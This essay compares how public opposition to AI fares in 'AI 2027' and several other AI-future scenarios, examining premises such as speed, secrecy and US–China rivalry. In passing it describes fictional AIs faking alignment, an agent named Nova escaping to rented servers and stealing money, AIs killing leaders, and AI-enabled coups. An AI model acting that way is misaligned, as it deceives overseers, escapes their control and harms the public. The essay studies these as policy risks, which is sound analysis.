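OpenBrain's net approval in March is about −20, up from nearly −40 in August. The AI Futures Project does not explain the improvement. Under the thermostat model, some of the anger may have faded because the government did part of what people wanted. People may also give the company credit for shutting down Agent-4. Either way, OpenBrain has become less unpopular while AI has become a more important issue, so the company's approval rating is a poor guide to how much people want AI to stop.

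The approaching election does restrain the committee in one respect. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the members support different candidates, so they decide to give both major parties the same access. Some members have idealistic reasons, but they also know that one of them could become a whistleblower and that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if the committee chose the next President. The public therefore influences the decision before hearing about it. The October leak may have helped to make the threat of exposure and backlash believable.

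In July 2028 the United States and China sign a treaty to replace their AI chips with chips that can run only a jointly designed AI, which will enforce the agreement. AI 2027 lists public support for a deal among the reasons, along with unease at the speed of progress and a convincing case from the AIs that each side could verify the other's compliance. The American public, which has long felt that AI was inflicted on it, starts to feel optimistic for the first time in years, and the Vice President's poll numbers rise sharply.

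Public support probably makes it easier for the President to accept a treaty that is already attractive. Most Americans also favour talks in the race ending, but there the President refuses them. In July of the slowdown ending, the AIs have written a treaty that gives both governments practically everything they want, so he gives up very little by agreeing, and his Vice President is four months from an election. Public opinion is also not quite independent by then, because in May the government released a version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI.

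### Where the pressure gets through

Public opposition does change some outcomes in *AI 2027*. Public anger helps to create the Oversight Committee, and in one ending it helps to produce the vote on which human survival depends. It is also the most likely reason for the unemployment insurance in August and the payments after the vote. These measures are easier to win than a slowdown because they do not reduce America's lead over China, which the White House cares about most.

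Two of the conditions for democratic leverage are disapproval, which is present from the start of AI 2027, and salience, which rises sharply with the leak. Another is a clear demand, but in October people want incompatible things, so officials can choose which demands to satisfy. Conflicting demands cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the President in the race ending turns down talks that most Americans clearly support. Nobody who could overrule him tries to, and voters cannot remove him in time.

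The leak comes in October 2027, and the AI Futures Project describes December as probably the last month in which the humans in the race ending had any plausible chance of keeping control. That leaves the public at most three months to act, with no national election in that time. If OpenBrain had in January published what Agent-2 could do, the public would have had about nine months before the committee's vote, though it might not have used them well. In May 2027 most people, including academics, politicians and journalists, still underestimate the pace of progress, partly because few have seen the newest models and partly because superintelligence sounds to them like science fiction.

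## Public opposition in other AI scenarios of 2024 to 2026

In *AI 2027* the public learns about Agent-4 in October 2027, and by the end of December it is probably too late to act. Other scenarios have slower progress, more open companies or a more cooperative government. Comparing them helps show whether more time or more information would give the public more influence.

Four texts describe the public in enough detail to compare. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. It varies how fast AI comes to automate its own research and whether one organisation or several control the most advanced systems. Romeo Dean, the *AI 2027* co-author who forecast chip supplies, wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* over three Sundays as a central guess about how AI will develop. L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*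 (2025) follows politics and the economy for fifteen years. Yitz's *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (2025) keeps most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions but changes the politics, so that superhuman AI does not arrive by 2030.

In these texts, AI takes control only in one branch of Dean's story and in one ending of Take-off, the Centre's fastest scenario. In L Rudolf L's story, AI systems mostly do what their owners want, and the danger is that the owners stop needing other people.

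The texts are also not independent of *AI 2027*. Dean helped write it, Yitz was responding to it, and the Centre for Future Generations thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their input, without implying that they endorse the result. If the stories agree about the public, that may only be because their authors read and talk to each other.

The table groups the stories by how much influence the public has. Dean's story appears twice because the public's role in it changes.

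| The public is | Story | What people do | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, from 2033 | Nothing that Dean describes | Nothing |
| Hostile but ineffective | Centre for Future Generations, Arms race | Protest against secret state projects | Very little |
| Hostile but ineffective | Centre for Future Generations, Plateau (second ending) | Protest against AI-driven hacking | Governments ban later releases, but the harmful model stays online |
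| Hostile but ineffective | Centre for Future Generations, Take-off | Protest after a biological attack | Governments regulate laboratories |
| Won over | *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, 2028–2032 | Vote on AI | Limits on companion apps and on firing people |
| Won over | *A History of the Future* | Vote and campaign over jobs | Protected jobs and licences to run robots |
| Effective | Centre for Future Generations, Diplomacy | Demand oversight after an AI escapes | A pause in releases and, in one ending, a licensing treaty |
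| Partly effective | *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Oppose AI during a chip shortage | A limit on OpenBrain's use of chips |

### Absent at the decisive moment

In Dean's story, AI is the most important issue in the US election of November 2032. Two months later, the leading AI companies have fully automated their programming. In April one company's AI, which is better at research than any human, helps invent a far more efficient kind of AI. The company spends about two months working out how to make the new system love humans, then starts training it because it fears rivals have the same algorithms. By the end of the summer it has a superintelligence. The AI is fond of people for a while, as a child is fond of toys, but about a century later it destroys the solar system to make room for something it values more.

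The company's researchers have plenty of evidence that their earlier models are misaligned, as OpenBrain's safety team does in *AI 2027*, but Dean describes no leak. The government is poorly informed, and the company decides how fast to develop AI. Voters have just had their say on AI, and they will not choose another president until 2036.

Dean's other branch is slower and less secret. In 2033 the media widely report the key breakthrough, and the American and Chinese governments hold a summit about it. They agree to some limits on military and biological uses of AI, but both secretly break them. The public still has no visible part in what follows. China overtakes the United States in making AI chips, the two sides sabotage each other's projects, and China wins the resulting war. American voters could have persuaded their government to slow down without preventing this, because the AI that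 decides the outcome is Chinese.

This doesn't necessarily mean Dean expects the public to be powerless. He calls his endings open-ended and weak, and with only three Sundays to write, he had to leave something out.

### Hostile but ineffective

The Arms race scenario has the most secretive government in the set. In 2026 the American President starts a joint project with the three leading AI companies, and only about 200 employees and officials know of it. The companies tell their other staff vague lies. By 2027 the project is an open secret, as is its Chinese counterpart, and both countries' companies have almost stopped releasing models. Congress holds hearings, but officials and chief executives defend the project and reveal very little. Protests for transparency in several countries have little effect. Some professors resign from their research, and activism among technology workers causes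 tension at companies with government contracts.

The protesters ask for information, which would not by itself slow the project. They also face a government that believes it is in a new cold war. In July 2028 China's President offers a pause on military AI, and Washington refuses because it has no reliable way to check that China would comply. In one ending, the United States agrees to pause some military programmes only after China blockades Taiwan and threatens to use nuclear weapons. That pause is part of what might have reassured the protesters, but protest movements have no comparable way to force one.

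In the second Plateau ending, the dangerous model is available to everyone, so secrecy cannot explain why public opposition fails. In late 2027 a company called OmniAI publishes the weights of a powerful model, the numbers people need to run it on their own computers. Civil society groups warn that nobody will be able to take the model back. Governments ignore them, partly because European public services have come to rely on free models. In December a group of researchers breaks the model's safeguards, and hackers use uncensored versions to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. Protests break out in major capitals, but copies of the weights have already spread across the internet.

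In the following months, the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of models above a certain size. The Centre for Future Generations doesn't say how much the protests contributed to the bans. A large breach of American servers also preceded them and may have mattered more. The bans can prevent further releases but can't recall the model already published. Activists who had warned about the danger beforehand had a better chance of preventing the harm, but they had no disaster to cite as evidence.

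In the Take-off scenario, some researchers at the leading company, FrontierAI, suspect late in 2027 that its models are only pretending to be aligned. A rival company asks the government to slow development, and the government ignores it. Somebody blows the whistle, but a sophisticated smear campaign discredits them. Before the year ends, FrontierAI releases a free model that it calls artificial general intelligence. The public is enthralled, and most people do not know that the model is five months out of date. In *AI 2027*, the October leak reaches a public that already dislikes OpenBrain, and it leads to hearings and a committee. FrontierAI's whistleblower prompts neither, perhaps because the company discredits them and then releases a model that people like.

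The second warning, in 2029, is much harder to dismiss. Terrorists use a free AI model with its safeguards removed to design a virus, and release it at an international airport. A strict lockdown prevents an epidemic, although a few people die. Protesters are furious, and many feel that AI threatens their existence. Governments crack down on biology laboratories, test wastewater, speed up vaccine production and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. These measures would help against another virus but do nothing to slow AI, and by 2030 AI systems are running entire organisations.

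In one of the two Take-off endings, the AI systems later kill dozens of leaders, and countries hold emergency elections. The new leaders all want to build robots faster, because by then the AIs are choosing or threatening the people in power.

In the last of these cases, the second ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Big AI scenario, five American companies dominate the economy, unemployment rises, and people protest because they have lost out economically. The scenario describes no response to the protests. The companies can seriously harm even the European Union for resisting them, just by withdrawing their services.

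### Won over with something else

The stories by Dean and L Rudolf L give voters more chances to affect AI than *AI 2027* does. Both include the 2028 and 2032 presidential elections, and in both the winning party copes with public anger without slowing AI.

In Dean's story, 4% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in 2028, up from about 0.5% in 2025. Unemployment has risen by only one percentage point, but about 8% of Americans have lost a job because of AI in the previous four years. Another 5% have found work that AI created, but they get much less media attention. AI is a major subject of the 2028 election, which JD Vance wins. His party has to satisfy both technology investors and supporters who dislike AI, so it leaves the companies alone and deals with social problems one at a time. In 2029 the government restricts some AI companions and media platforms and discourages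 companies from replacing staff with AI. These measures are very popular. The government also removes other regulations that the AI companies dislike.

By the 2032 election, unemployment has reached 10%, and the Democratic candidate promises a universal basic income and heavy taxes on AI products. Vance adds more limits on firing and on companion apps, and keeps enough anti-AI voters to win. Wlezien's thermostat model would predict something close to this, since some of these voters get enough of what they want that AI is no longer a reason for them to change sides. Even the Democrat's programme mostly shares out the money from AI, although the high taxes might have slowed the companies by reducing their income.

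Job losses on this scale could come much sooner. In Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an imagined financial memo from June 2028, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the American stock market falls 38%. The memo describes an economic crash, not an AI takeover, and Citrini calls it a scenario, not a prediction. Fortune (2026) reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, quickly published a rebuttal using current economic data. If Citrini's figures came true, Americans would elect a president five months later, so the party in power would have much less time to win people over than Vance has in Dean's story.

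L Rudolf L explains more fully why opposition to AI might stay weak while AI changes the economy. Companies find it easier to stop hiring than to fire people, so the first people harmed are young graduates who don't get hired. They are few and seldom vote. In the 2028 election, most voters can imagine losing office work to AI but haven't yet lost it.

Organisations with other aims also take over the opposition. More skilful political operators, who care more about office jobs and technology in general, take control of PauseAI, a real group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Some of its supporters leave to form a group that wants to return to the technology of 2020. Newspapers, unions and charities defend their members' jobs with AI safety arguments that they often don't quite understand. Another movement, which refuses to consume anything made by AI, gets the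 European Union to require labels on such material. The labels become as routine as cookie consent pop-ups.

The main political demand is for "human in the loop" laws, which require a person to take part in certain decisions. American Republicans oppose this as a scheme to protect Democratic voters' jobs, and a strong economy helps them win in 2028. The European Union passes a mild version. By the early 2030s companies admit in private that the humans are not really in the loop, and many office workers spend a few hours a day approving what AI has already decided. The law protects their income and status for a time but gives them very little control over AI.

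In the months before the 2032 election, robots take about 100,000 jobs. The Republicans promise a law under which ordinary Americans can borrow money to buy robots and sell their services locally. They win narrowly and pass it in 2033. For example, a plumber who has lost his business can own ten plumbing robots. But sellers need a licence for each local market, and people with money and connections soon get most of the licences. National leaders want calm at home so that they can build robots as fast as possible and beat China. The law does nothing to slow the buildup, and by 2035 factories are shipping enough robots each year to do the work of about 1.1 billion people.

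In this story, the public can still get some of what it wants if the powerful have to give up very little. In 2036 Americans are outraged by atrocities in Venezuela, and the President removes the country's government with almost no effort. At home, people are losing influence because the economy and the army no longer need them. Spending on citizens becomes like foreign aid, which leaders support on moral grounds but are always tempted to cut. Most American leaders still feel some duty to poorer citizens, so people are materially comfortable, but by 2040 AI systems make nearly all important decisions.

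### Effective, with help

The Diplomacy scenario from the Centre for Future Generations is the clearest case of the public getting results. In 2026 a company publishes research showing that one of its models nearly copied itself to an outside server. Experts are alarmed, but most policymakers find the result too obscure to care about. In late 2027 a popular AI agent called Nova escapes after a user tells it to make quick money. It copies itself to rented servers, sends scam messages and steals about $140,000 before FrontierAI and the American military shut it down.

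The theft is tiny compared with the damage in the Plateau scenario, but it is easy to understand. Journalists uncover the details, and people ask what a stronger model might do. The American President follows his political instincts and asks companies to pause further releases. Within months, governments meet in Washington and agree to pay for more safety research. Scientists reported almost the same behaviour a year earlier, so public attention seems to have changed the politicians' response.

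The President's pause applies to releases, and companies resume work on more capable models by the middle of 2028. In early 2029 a cautious company called EthosAI says it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. It asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain level, including those that companies use only internally. By then millions of people avoid AI on principle, and the company's statement adds to their influence. The two governments agree to restrict public releases and ban the open publication of very large models, but neither will stop developing AI at home because each fears the other.

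In the better ending, researchers find a reliable way to detect deception in AI, and dozens of countries sign a treaty in 2031 that requires companies to have a licence to develop advanced models. In the worse ending, safety research falls behind, the public loses faith in governments' ability to act together, and in 2031 a new American President announces a year-long trial of much more powerful AI inside classified government computer clusters. The public is equally alarmed at the start of both endings. The treaty also depends on a technical breakthrough, which protests could not guarantee.

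This scenario is weaker evidence for public influence than it first appears, because the Centre for Future Generations assumes from the outset that public concern drives government action and that a crisis leads countries to cooperate. The scenario shows how public pressure might work if governments were willing to respond, but not how likely they are to be willing.

Yitz's story has a less friendly government and a larger disaster. By late 2025 hostility to AI has grown sharply, but almost everyone who protests already uses it, and people worry more about a trade war and economic depression. In early 2026 a new video generator turns the film industry and much of the media against AI. People call for federal action, but the technology industry has too many allies in government for them to succeed.

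Then China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Chips become very scarce, which gives businesses, angry video gamers and everyone else who needs them a reason to want a limit on OpenBrain's use. The President, who also faces a surge of anti-AI feeling, signs an order capping the share of chips that OpenBrain can keep for itself. The order's stated purpose is to leave enough chips for other essential uses, which suits a President who would rather not seem hostile to technology.

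Public opposition probably slows AI less than the order suggests. The order applies only to OpenBrain, which reaches its legal limit in 2027, but Chinese developers also slow down as they run out of chips and ideas for using them better. Replacement factories will take more than four years to build. Because the shortage affects every developer, AI would probably have slowed down even if the public had supported it. The AI Futures Project accepted that shocks like these could happen. Yitz describes the story as semi-plausible, not as the most likely future.

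### Time and secrecy

These few linked texts cannot establish a trend, and the Centre for Future Generations designed its scenarios to differ from one another. But the texts suggest some reasons to doubt that more time would be enough for public opposition to stop AI developers. The public in *AI 2027* has at most three months to act after the leak. Dean gives voters more than four years between AI becoming a political issue and the start of the intelligence explosion, but they fail to slow AI development. L Rudolf L's public has even longer, but loses influence as machines replace workers and soldiers.

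More time lets people organise and vote, but it also lets governments find smaller concessions that satisfy them. The extra time helps the public more in the Diplomacy scenario because people already want something specific, and some companies and governments want it too. About four years pass between Nova's escape and the licensing treaty, whereas at the pace of *AI 2027* the contest would be over long before diplomats agreed on a text.

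Secrecy hinders public opposition most clearly in the Arms race scenario and in the fast branch of Dean's story, where people cannot object to systems they do not know about. But both writers who describe politicians winning over the public also describe AI products that people use every day. Familiarity makes AI a bigger political issue in those stories, mostly as a threat to jobs and relationships, but few voters connect the assistant on their computer with the far more capable systems that companies keep to themselves.

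Publishing everything would not solve this problem either, because in the Plateau scenario nobody can recall a model once its weights are online. Nova is more manageable because FrontierAI has not published its weights, although millions of people can use the model and see what it does. The authorities only have to find and shut down the stolen copies.

The public's success in that scenario also makes the next danger harder to detect. The United States and China restrict releases but not development, so the most capable models exist only inside companies and government projects. In the worse ending, universities and foreign safety institutes can test their methods only on older models, which may not be clever enough to hide what they are doing.

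## Why opposition fails in the stories, premise by premise

Nowhere in *AI 2027* does the AI Futures Project set out, as an argument, why a hostile public cannot stop OpenBrain. The reasons lie scattered through the plot, the footnotes and the appendices. Together they amount to six premises:

1. Speed: the decisive events follow one another faster than people can organise, legislate or vote.
2. Secrecy: the company uses its strongest systems internally, so the public reacts late.
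3. The rival: officials believe that slowing down means losing to China.
4. Concentration: only the President and a few people around him can stop the company.
5. Division: people who oppose AI want different things, and small concessions satisfy enough of them.
6. Dependence: once machines do the work, supply the revenue and fight the wars, people in power no longer need the public's cooperation.

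If all six premises are true, most of the country can oppose AI development and still change very little. But some premises are much better supported than others, and they don't all apply at the same point in the story.

### Speed

In the race ending, OpenBrain has an AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task by December 2027, two months after the leak and the vote. In the slowdown ending, this happens in April 2028. The next presidential election is in November 2028, so in both endings superintelligence exists before Americans choose a president.

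The writer Steve Newman objected that this pace is a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the slow remainder limits the whole. When AI does a fraction p of the work s times faster, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 95% of a job can be sped up, the whole job can never go more than 20 times as fast, however fast that 95% becomes. The forecast behind *AI 2027* assumes that humans working alone would need about a century to reach superintelligence, and it implies a speedup of about 250 times. That is possible only if no more than 0.4% of the original work still goes at human speed.

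The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. By the time the largest speedups arrive, the story's AIs are better than the best human researchers at every part of the job, so no part of the work has to wait for slower humans. Greenblatt agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious limit. But he thought superhuman researchers might get more than 100 times as much out of the same chips, partly because he guessed that a typical employee of an AI company gets about a tenth as much out of them as the best one. His estimate extends a rough comparison between humans far beyond the human range, so the speed premise is plausible but far from secure.

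Even in a slower explosion, voters might not be able to replace the President in time. In the project's slow case, the leak would come near the end of 2030 and superintelligence at the end of 2031, both between the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032. Congress would have about a year to act after the leak instead of ten weeks, and the midterm elections of November 2030 would take place close to the leak.

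Kokotajlo's more recent median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of his interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. On that timeline, a presidential election would take place just before the intelligence explosion. Like the voters of 2032 in Dean's story, voters could express a view on AI in general but would know little about the systems that were about to matter most.

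The AI Futures Project also grants that outside shocks, including public unrest, could delay superintelligence. Its example gives a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest a hypothetical 30% chance each. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 66% (1 − 0.7³).

### Secrecy

Researchers had warned for years that AI able to automate AI research would be dangerous, mainly because a company could use it internally and move too fast for anyone to make it safe. In a note, the AI Futures Project explains that OpenBrain uses this same danger to justify not informing the public.

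Keeping a model in-house also postpones the harm that would anger people. In May 2027 OpenBrain has not released Agent-2 or Agent-3 and has no plans to, which gives the White House more time before the job losses begin.

Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI and is now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, doubted in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that a company could develop AI this way for long. He compared AI progress to a system that regulates itself. The faster AI improves and spreads, the stronger the forces that slow it down. Companies that serve huge numbers of customers turn into large organisations that innovate less. Chips that run products are not available for research, and each year's chip supply is mostly fixed well in advance. People also demand a crackdown when AI disrupts their lives, and Leicht expected them to react more violently to sudden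 change. He contrasted the mechanisation of weaving, which was quick and led to uprisings, with that of farming, which was slow enough for institutions to adapt.

Leicht argues that a company that tried to avoid all this by releasing very little would run out of support. Developers will soon ask for investments worth a sizeable part of a major country's GDP, and he thinks neither investors nor governments will keep providing money and political backing based on predictions alone. They will want to see AI working throughout the economy, not just a few secret contributions to cyberwarfare.

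The AI Futures Project agreed that these forces are real and important. But it replied that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations to investors could keep the money coming for that long. As evidence, it cited Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $30 billion that had never made a product. It added that development need not be completely secret, and that companies would have more freedom to choose what to release.

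The example is weaker than it looks, because a valuation is an estimate of what a company is worth, not money it has received, and in *AI 2027* the industry is already spending $400 billion a year on datacentres by the beginning of 2026. But Leicht's own point about chips helps the project, because if most of the computing power for 2027 was settled in 2025, a company may need little new money to get through a one-year intelligence explosion. OpenBrain also meets part of Leicht's condition, because it sells Agent-1 from early 2026 and a cheaper version of Agent-3 from July 2027, and keeps only its best models to itself.

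The reply works only if the explosion is short. If it took five years, OpenBrain would have to persuade investors to fund several rounds of rising costs, and it would probably have to release much more. Leicht concedes that people who expect a software-driven explosion may not find his model persuasive.

The project's answer is also mostly about money, but Leicht had made a political argument too. He thought that the Trump administration's promises about jobs made a crackdown extremely likely, and that if the President did nothing, the Democratic candidate in 2028 or a state government would take up the cause. Secrecy does not explain why this doesn't happen in *AI 2027*, because by July 2027 the public is already angry and is using a model that has almost ended the hiring of programmers. The candidate would come too late, but a state legislature might act in time, and the scenario describes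 no attempt by a state to regulate OpenBrain.

Kokotajlo now recommends policies that would make secrecy much harder. He told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. Among other measures, Rodriguez and Cox list a requirement that companies use, for example, 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research. That would turn the trade-off Leicht describes between serving customers and doing research into a legal limit.

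### The rival

In *AI 2027*, fear of China decides more disputes than anything the public does. It is why the White House keeps going in August despite the polls, and one of the two reasons OpenBrain's leaders do not stop using Agent-4 in September. In October, it is the main argument for continuing, apart from arguments that depend on the evidence about Agent-4.

China's offer of a treaty in the race ending is a good test of this premise. If officials are racing only because they are afraid of losing, they should welcome a pause by both sides, but the President refuses because America is winning. The arguments for continuing would rule out a pause whatever the size of the lead. In October, when DeepCent is two months behind, the people who want to continue say the lead is too small to risk. In November, when it is three months behind, OpenBrain's leaders say there is no reason to stop.

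Officials could defend the refusal by saying that China would cheat. In the slowdown ending, such doubts do block a deal in December 2027. Neither government is convinced that monitoring would expose cheating, and neither wants to look as if it has given in. But an appendix to AI 2027 describes a crude method that would be fairly hard to evade, in which both countries switch off their AI chips and inspectors confirm it. Each side would assume that the other had hidden a few chips, but a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. The better smuggler would gain an advantage over many years, but the risk looks small over the few months that OpenBrain's safety researchers need. The drawback is that both countries would lose the use of most of their AI. The President in the race ending never gets as far as discussing the method.

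Slowing down does not lose the race in the story either. After the vote to slow down, DeepCent catches up, and by December the two companies have AIs of similar ability. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a research multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. It has five times DeepCent's computing power by then, and American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40%. But OpenBrain gets much of that computing power when the President shuts down its American competitors. The slowdown does sacrifice America's lead, as some researchers and executives argued in October that it would, but only temporarily.

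Kokotajlo has since become more doubtful of the premise. Rodriguez and Cox report his view that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. This approach would have worked better early in *AI 2027* than at the time of the vote, because DeepCent relies on a stolen copy of Agent-2 and on secrets from spies until August, when it loses its last spy and has to train its own models.

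*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation and not a prediction, centres on a verified deal. In it, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the case for such a deal is that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large datacentres that governments could declare to each other, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. But the project gives such a deal only a 5–20% chance. The obstacle is what governments want and believe, so a public that disagrees with them has to change officials' minds or replace them.

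### Who can say stop

OpenBrain sees the executive branch as the only body able to stop it. In a note, the AI Futures Project says Congress and the courts cannot stop it because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

The rest of the same note suggests that other bodies matter more than this. The favours OpenBrain hopes for from the White House include overriding state laws, which would be unnecessary if state governments were powerless to harm the company.

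Courts also have some power in the story. When the White House considers taking computing power from OpenBrain's competitors in August, *AI 2027* says this would be a huge legal and political nightmare if their chief executives resisted. In the slowdown ending, the President manages it only because those executives agree not to sue and accept token payments. Five companies with good lawyers could therefore have delayed the President. Ordinary people would find it harder to delay OpenBrain, because a court generally needs a plaintiff who has suffered a specific injury and a law that the defendant may have broken, and *AI 2027* mentions no law against running Agent-4.

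Congress could pass such a law, but the President could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The nuclear freeze campaigners did best when Congress withheld money for the MX missile. Withholding money would be much less effective against OpenBrain, which is funded mainly by private investment and sales. Cancelling its defence contract might even backfire, because the Oversight Committee exists only as an amendment to that contract. In July 2026 Axios listed gridlock in the real Congress among the obstacles to the project's proposals.

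Local opposition can stop a datacentre before anyone builds it. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview with Leicht from before the 2026 midterm elections, covers protests against datacentres across the United States. Leicht thought companies could usually buy off a town, for example by investing in its schools. He was less sure about states, where politicians can point to a particular building and connect it to national arguments about money and outside influence. The United States is also running short of the sites companies want, which have a grid connection and quick access to power, but companies could still build in allied countries such as Australia.

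However, a town or state that refuses a permit affects only future construction. By October 2027 OpenBrain's datacentres are already running, and most of its extra speed comes from better algorithms. The same refusals in 2025 or 2026 would have left the company with less computing power when the explosion began.

Opponents could also make AI more expensive, as they did with nuclear reactors, but the price would have to rise enormously to delay developers much. The AI Futures Project considered a similar question after the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI datacentre by 15–17%. It replied that the computation used for the largest AI models grows about fourfold every year. At that rate, a 17% increase in cost would set a company back about six weeks, and a doubling would set it back only six months.

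The claim that only the President can stop OpenBrain is therefore close to true in October 2027, but much less accurate for the two years before. States, courts and towns have real powers, most of which work best on a company that is still building.

### Division and partial relief

Opponents of AI in the story disagree partly because the harm is hard to see. After the July release, everyone knows something big is happening, but they can't agree on what it is. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote work that existed in 2024, but it has also created jobs. Unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year, and economists are still divided about the effects.

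*Artificial Debates*, an Artificial Futures blog post on the politics of AI, argues that disagreement of this kind would not last. A political opportunist would notice the anger and unite it behind a demand that anyone can understand: "ban it". The post gives three reasons. Radical messages are easier to communicate than moderate ones. Many voters are already hostile and need only a movement to join, and the post cites British research in which the two most alarmed groups make up 45% of the population. Nobody has explained to the public why companies are building AI, so the opportunist's opponents would have no answer ready. Popular products have been banned before, as alcohol was in the United States for thirteen years.

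In the slowdown ending, no candidate in the March 2028 primaries offers to stop AI. The five months since the leak are not long to build a new movement, but at least one of the legislators who had called stopping AI their top priority would probably have run for president on that promise or endorsed someone who did.

A populist who won would still have to turn "ban it" into a law, and the easiest laws to pass might miss the danger. Before the midterms, Leicht told ChinaTalk that politicians in both parties were avoiding the issue because they did not know which way opinion would go or what policies to ask for. He expected the next Congress to feel it had to act, but he warned that some measures only sound safe. A government can strictly regulate the models that companies release and still do little about the scenarios that frighten him most.

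Leicht thought that catastrophic risk would struggle to become a major political issue, whereas a few concentrated layoffs among young office workers could make unemployment one very quickly. As remedies, he discusses subsidies for hiring junior staff, fairer taxes on labour and a higher corporate income tax to pay for both. None would slow AI down much, and he does not intend them to. He wants to keep the economy productive while compensating the people who lose out. So a government does not have to be cynical to offer relief that leaves the pace of AI alone, because such relief may be the best answer to the problem that most voters complain about.

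### Dependence

Besides voting, the public has power because a government needs people's taxes, their work and, in a war, their willingness to fight, all of which they can withhold. Several writers argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this need. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they cannot run without them. As AI takes over more roles, people could gradually lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* compares AI to oil. A government funded by oil revenue has less reason to invest in its citizens, and one funded by AI revenue might have even less. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a sudden version, in which a small group uses AI to stage a coup without needing many soldiers or officials to cooperate.

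These ideas appear in the later parts of AI 2027. In the slowdown ending, people realise in 2029 that almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, as in a poor country with giant oil fields, and the AI Futures Project refers readers to *The Intelligence Curse*. An appendix explains how someone might seize power. Once an army of AI-controlled drones is stronger than the human army, it no longer matters what human soldiers are willing to fight for. A leader could also use loyal AIs to replace officials, including the allies who helped him take over. Citizens could still protest or strike, but nobody in power would need to give way.

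The public still has power in October 2027, so losing it cannot explain what happens then. Most people still have jobs, soldiers are human, and mass production of the new robots does not begin until 2028. A general strike would have done serious damage, but the public does not use this power. OpenBrain's employees do use theirs when they save the CEO's job.

But the employees, who are best placed to halt AI research by refusing to work, are also the first to lose that power, before most of the public has lost anything. In June, OpenBrain's best researchers know that these are the last few months in which their labour matters. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would be far better for the world if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last, but that they are doing the reverse.

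It is also doubtful that people who are no longer needed must lose their rights. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. The AI Futures Project itself calls a power grab "far from inevitable". If developers can make AIs loyal to a person, they can very probably make AIs that obey the law. Military systems could refuse to help with a coup. Governments could require political advice from AI to follow published principles, and let many people monitor the most powerful systems. The project leaves open whether the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending eventually gives up its control of AI. If its members disagree, one side may appeal to Congress, and power could spread from there back to the public.

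People would need safeguards like these before they lost their economic power, because afterwards they would have little to bargain with. The project's plan for a good outcome does not preserve that power. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo describes an America in which only 8% of people have paid work by 2036–37 and the rest live comfortably on a citizens' dividend. Democracy survives there because many companies in many countries have equally good AI and publish how they train it, so no single group can use it to control the others. If that balance broke down, people would have to defend themselves without the threat of a strike.

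### Taking the premises away

Removing the premises from *AI 2027* one at a time is one way to see how much each contributes. The results are judgements about a fictional world, and the October vote is easy to change because the margin is 6–4.

| Premise removed | The October vote | After a vote to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Probably the same | Congress has about a year to reverse it |
| Secrecy | May change, because outside experts find proof sooner | Outsiders can see whether the quick fixes worked |
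| The rival | Probably changes | The President has little reason to refuse a pause |
| Concentration | Depends on whether OpenBrain needs permission to continue | Other bodies can intervene, but slowly |
| Division | Probably the same | The President can still refuse |
| Dependence | The same | Helps little if the AI is already in control |

The rival, DeepCent, matters most before the vote. Without it, the people who want to continue could say only that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, which is an argument for more testing. OpenBrain would still have American competitors, three to nine months behind at the start of the story, but in July those companies were asking for regulation to slow OpenBrain down. Officials' belief in the race can also defeat opposition on its own. China's willingness to pause would not be enough if officials still wanted to win, as the refusal in November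 shows.

Removing secrecy would change the vote mainly by producing better evidence. If the outside researchers who help expose Agent-4 in the slowdown ending had been studying OpenBrain's models since the spring, the committee might have had proof before it voted, or OpenBrain might have trained Agent-4 differently. A better-informed public would also help, but it would need experts to check the company's claims.

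Concentrating the decision in a few people can help the public as well as hurt it. Getting six committee members to agree to a stop is easier than getting the President, Congress and the courts to agree. In the slowdown ending, two people changing their minds are enough to stop Agent-4, and they act within weeks. Spreading the decision among more bodies would help the public only if OpenBrain needed each body's permission to continue, as a reactor needs a licence. Otherwise, opponents would have to persuade each additional body while the model kept running.

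If only the pace changed, the same ten people would hear the same arguments and would probably vote the same way, but their decision would no longer be final. A slower explosion would also weaken other premises, since OpenBrain would find it harder to keep investors happy in secret, and Congress and the courts would have time to act. Speed therefore explains why nobody can correct the mistake better than it explains why the committee votes to continue. More time would not guarantee a correction, as voters in Dean's and L Rudolf L's stories discover.

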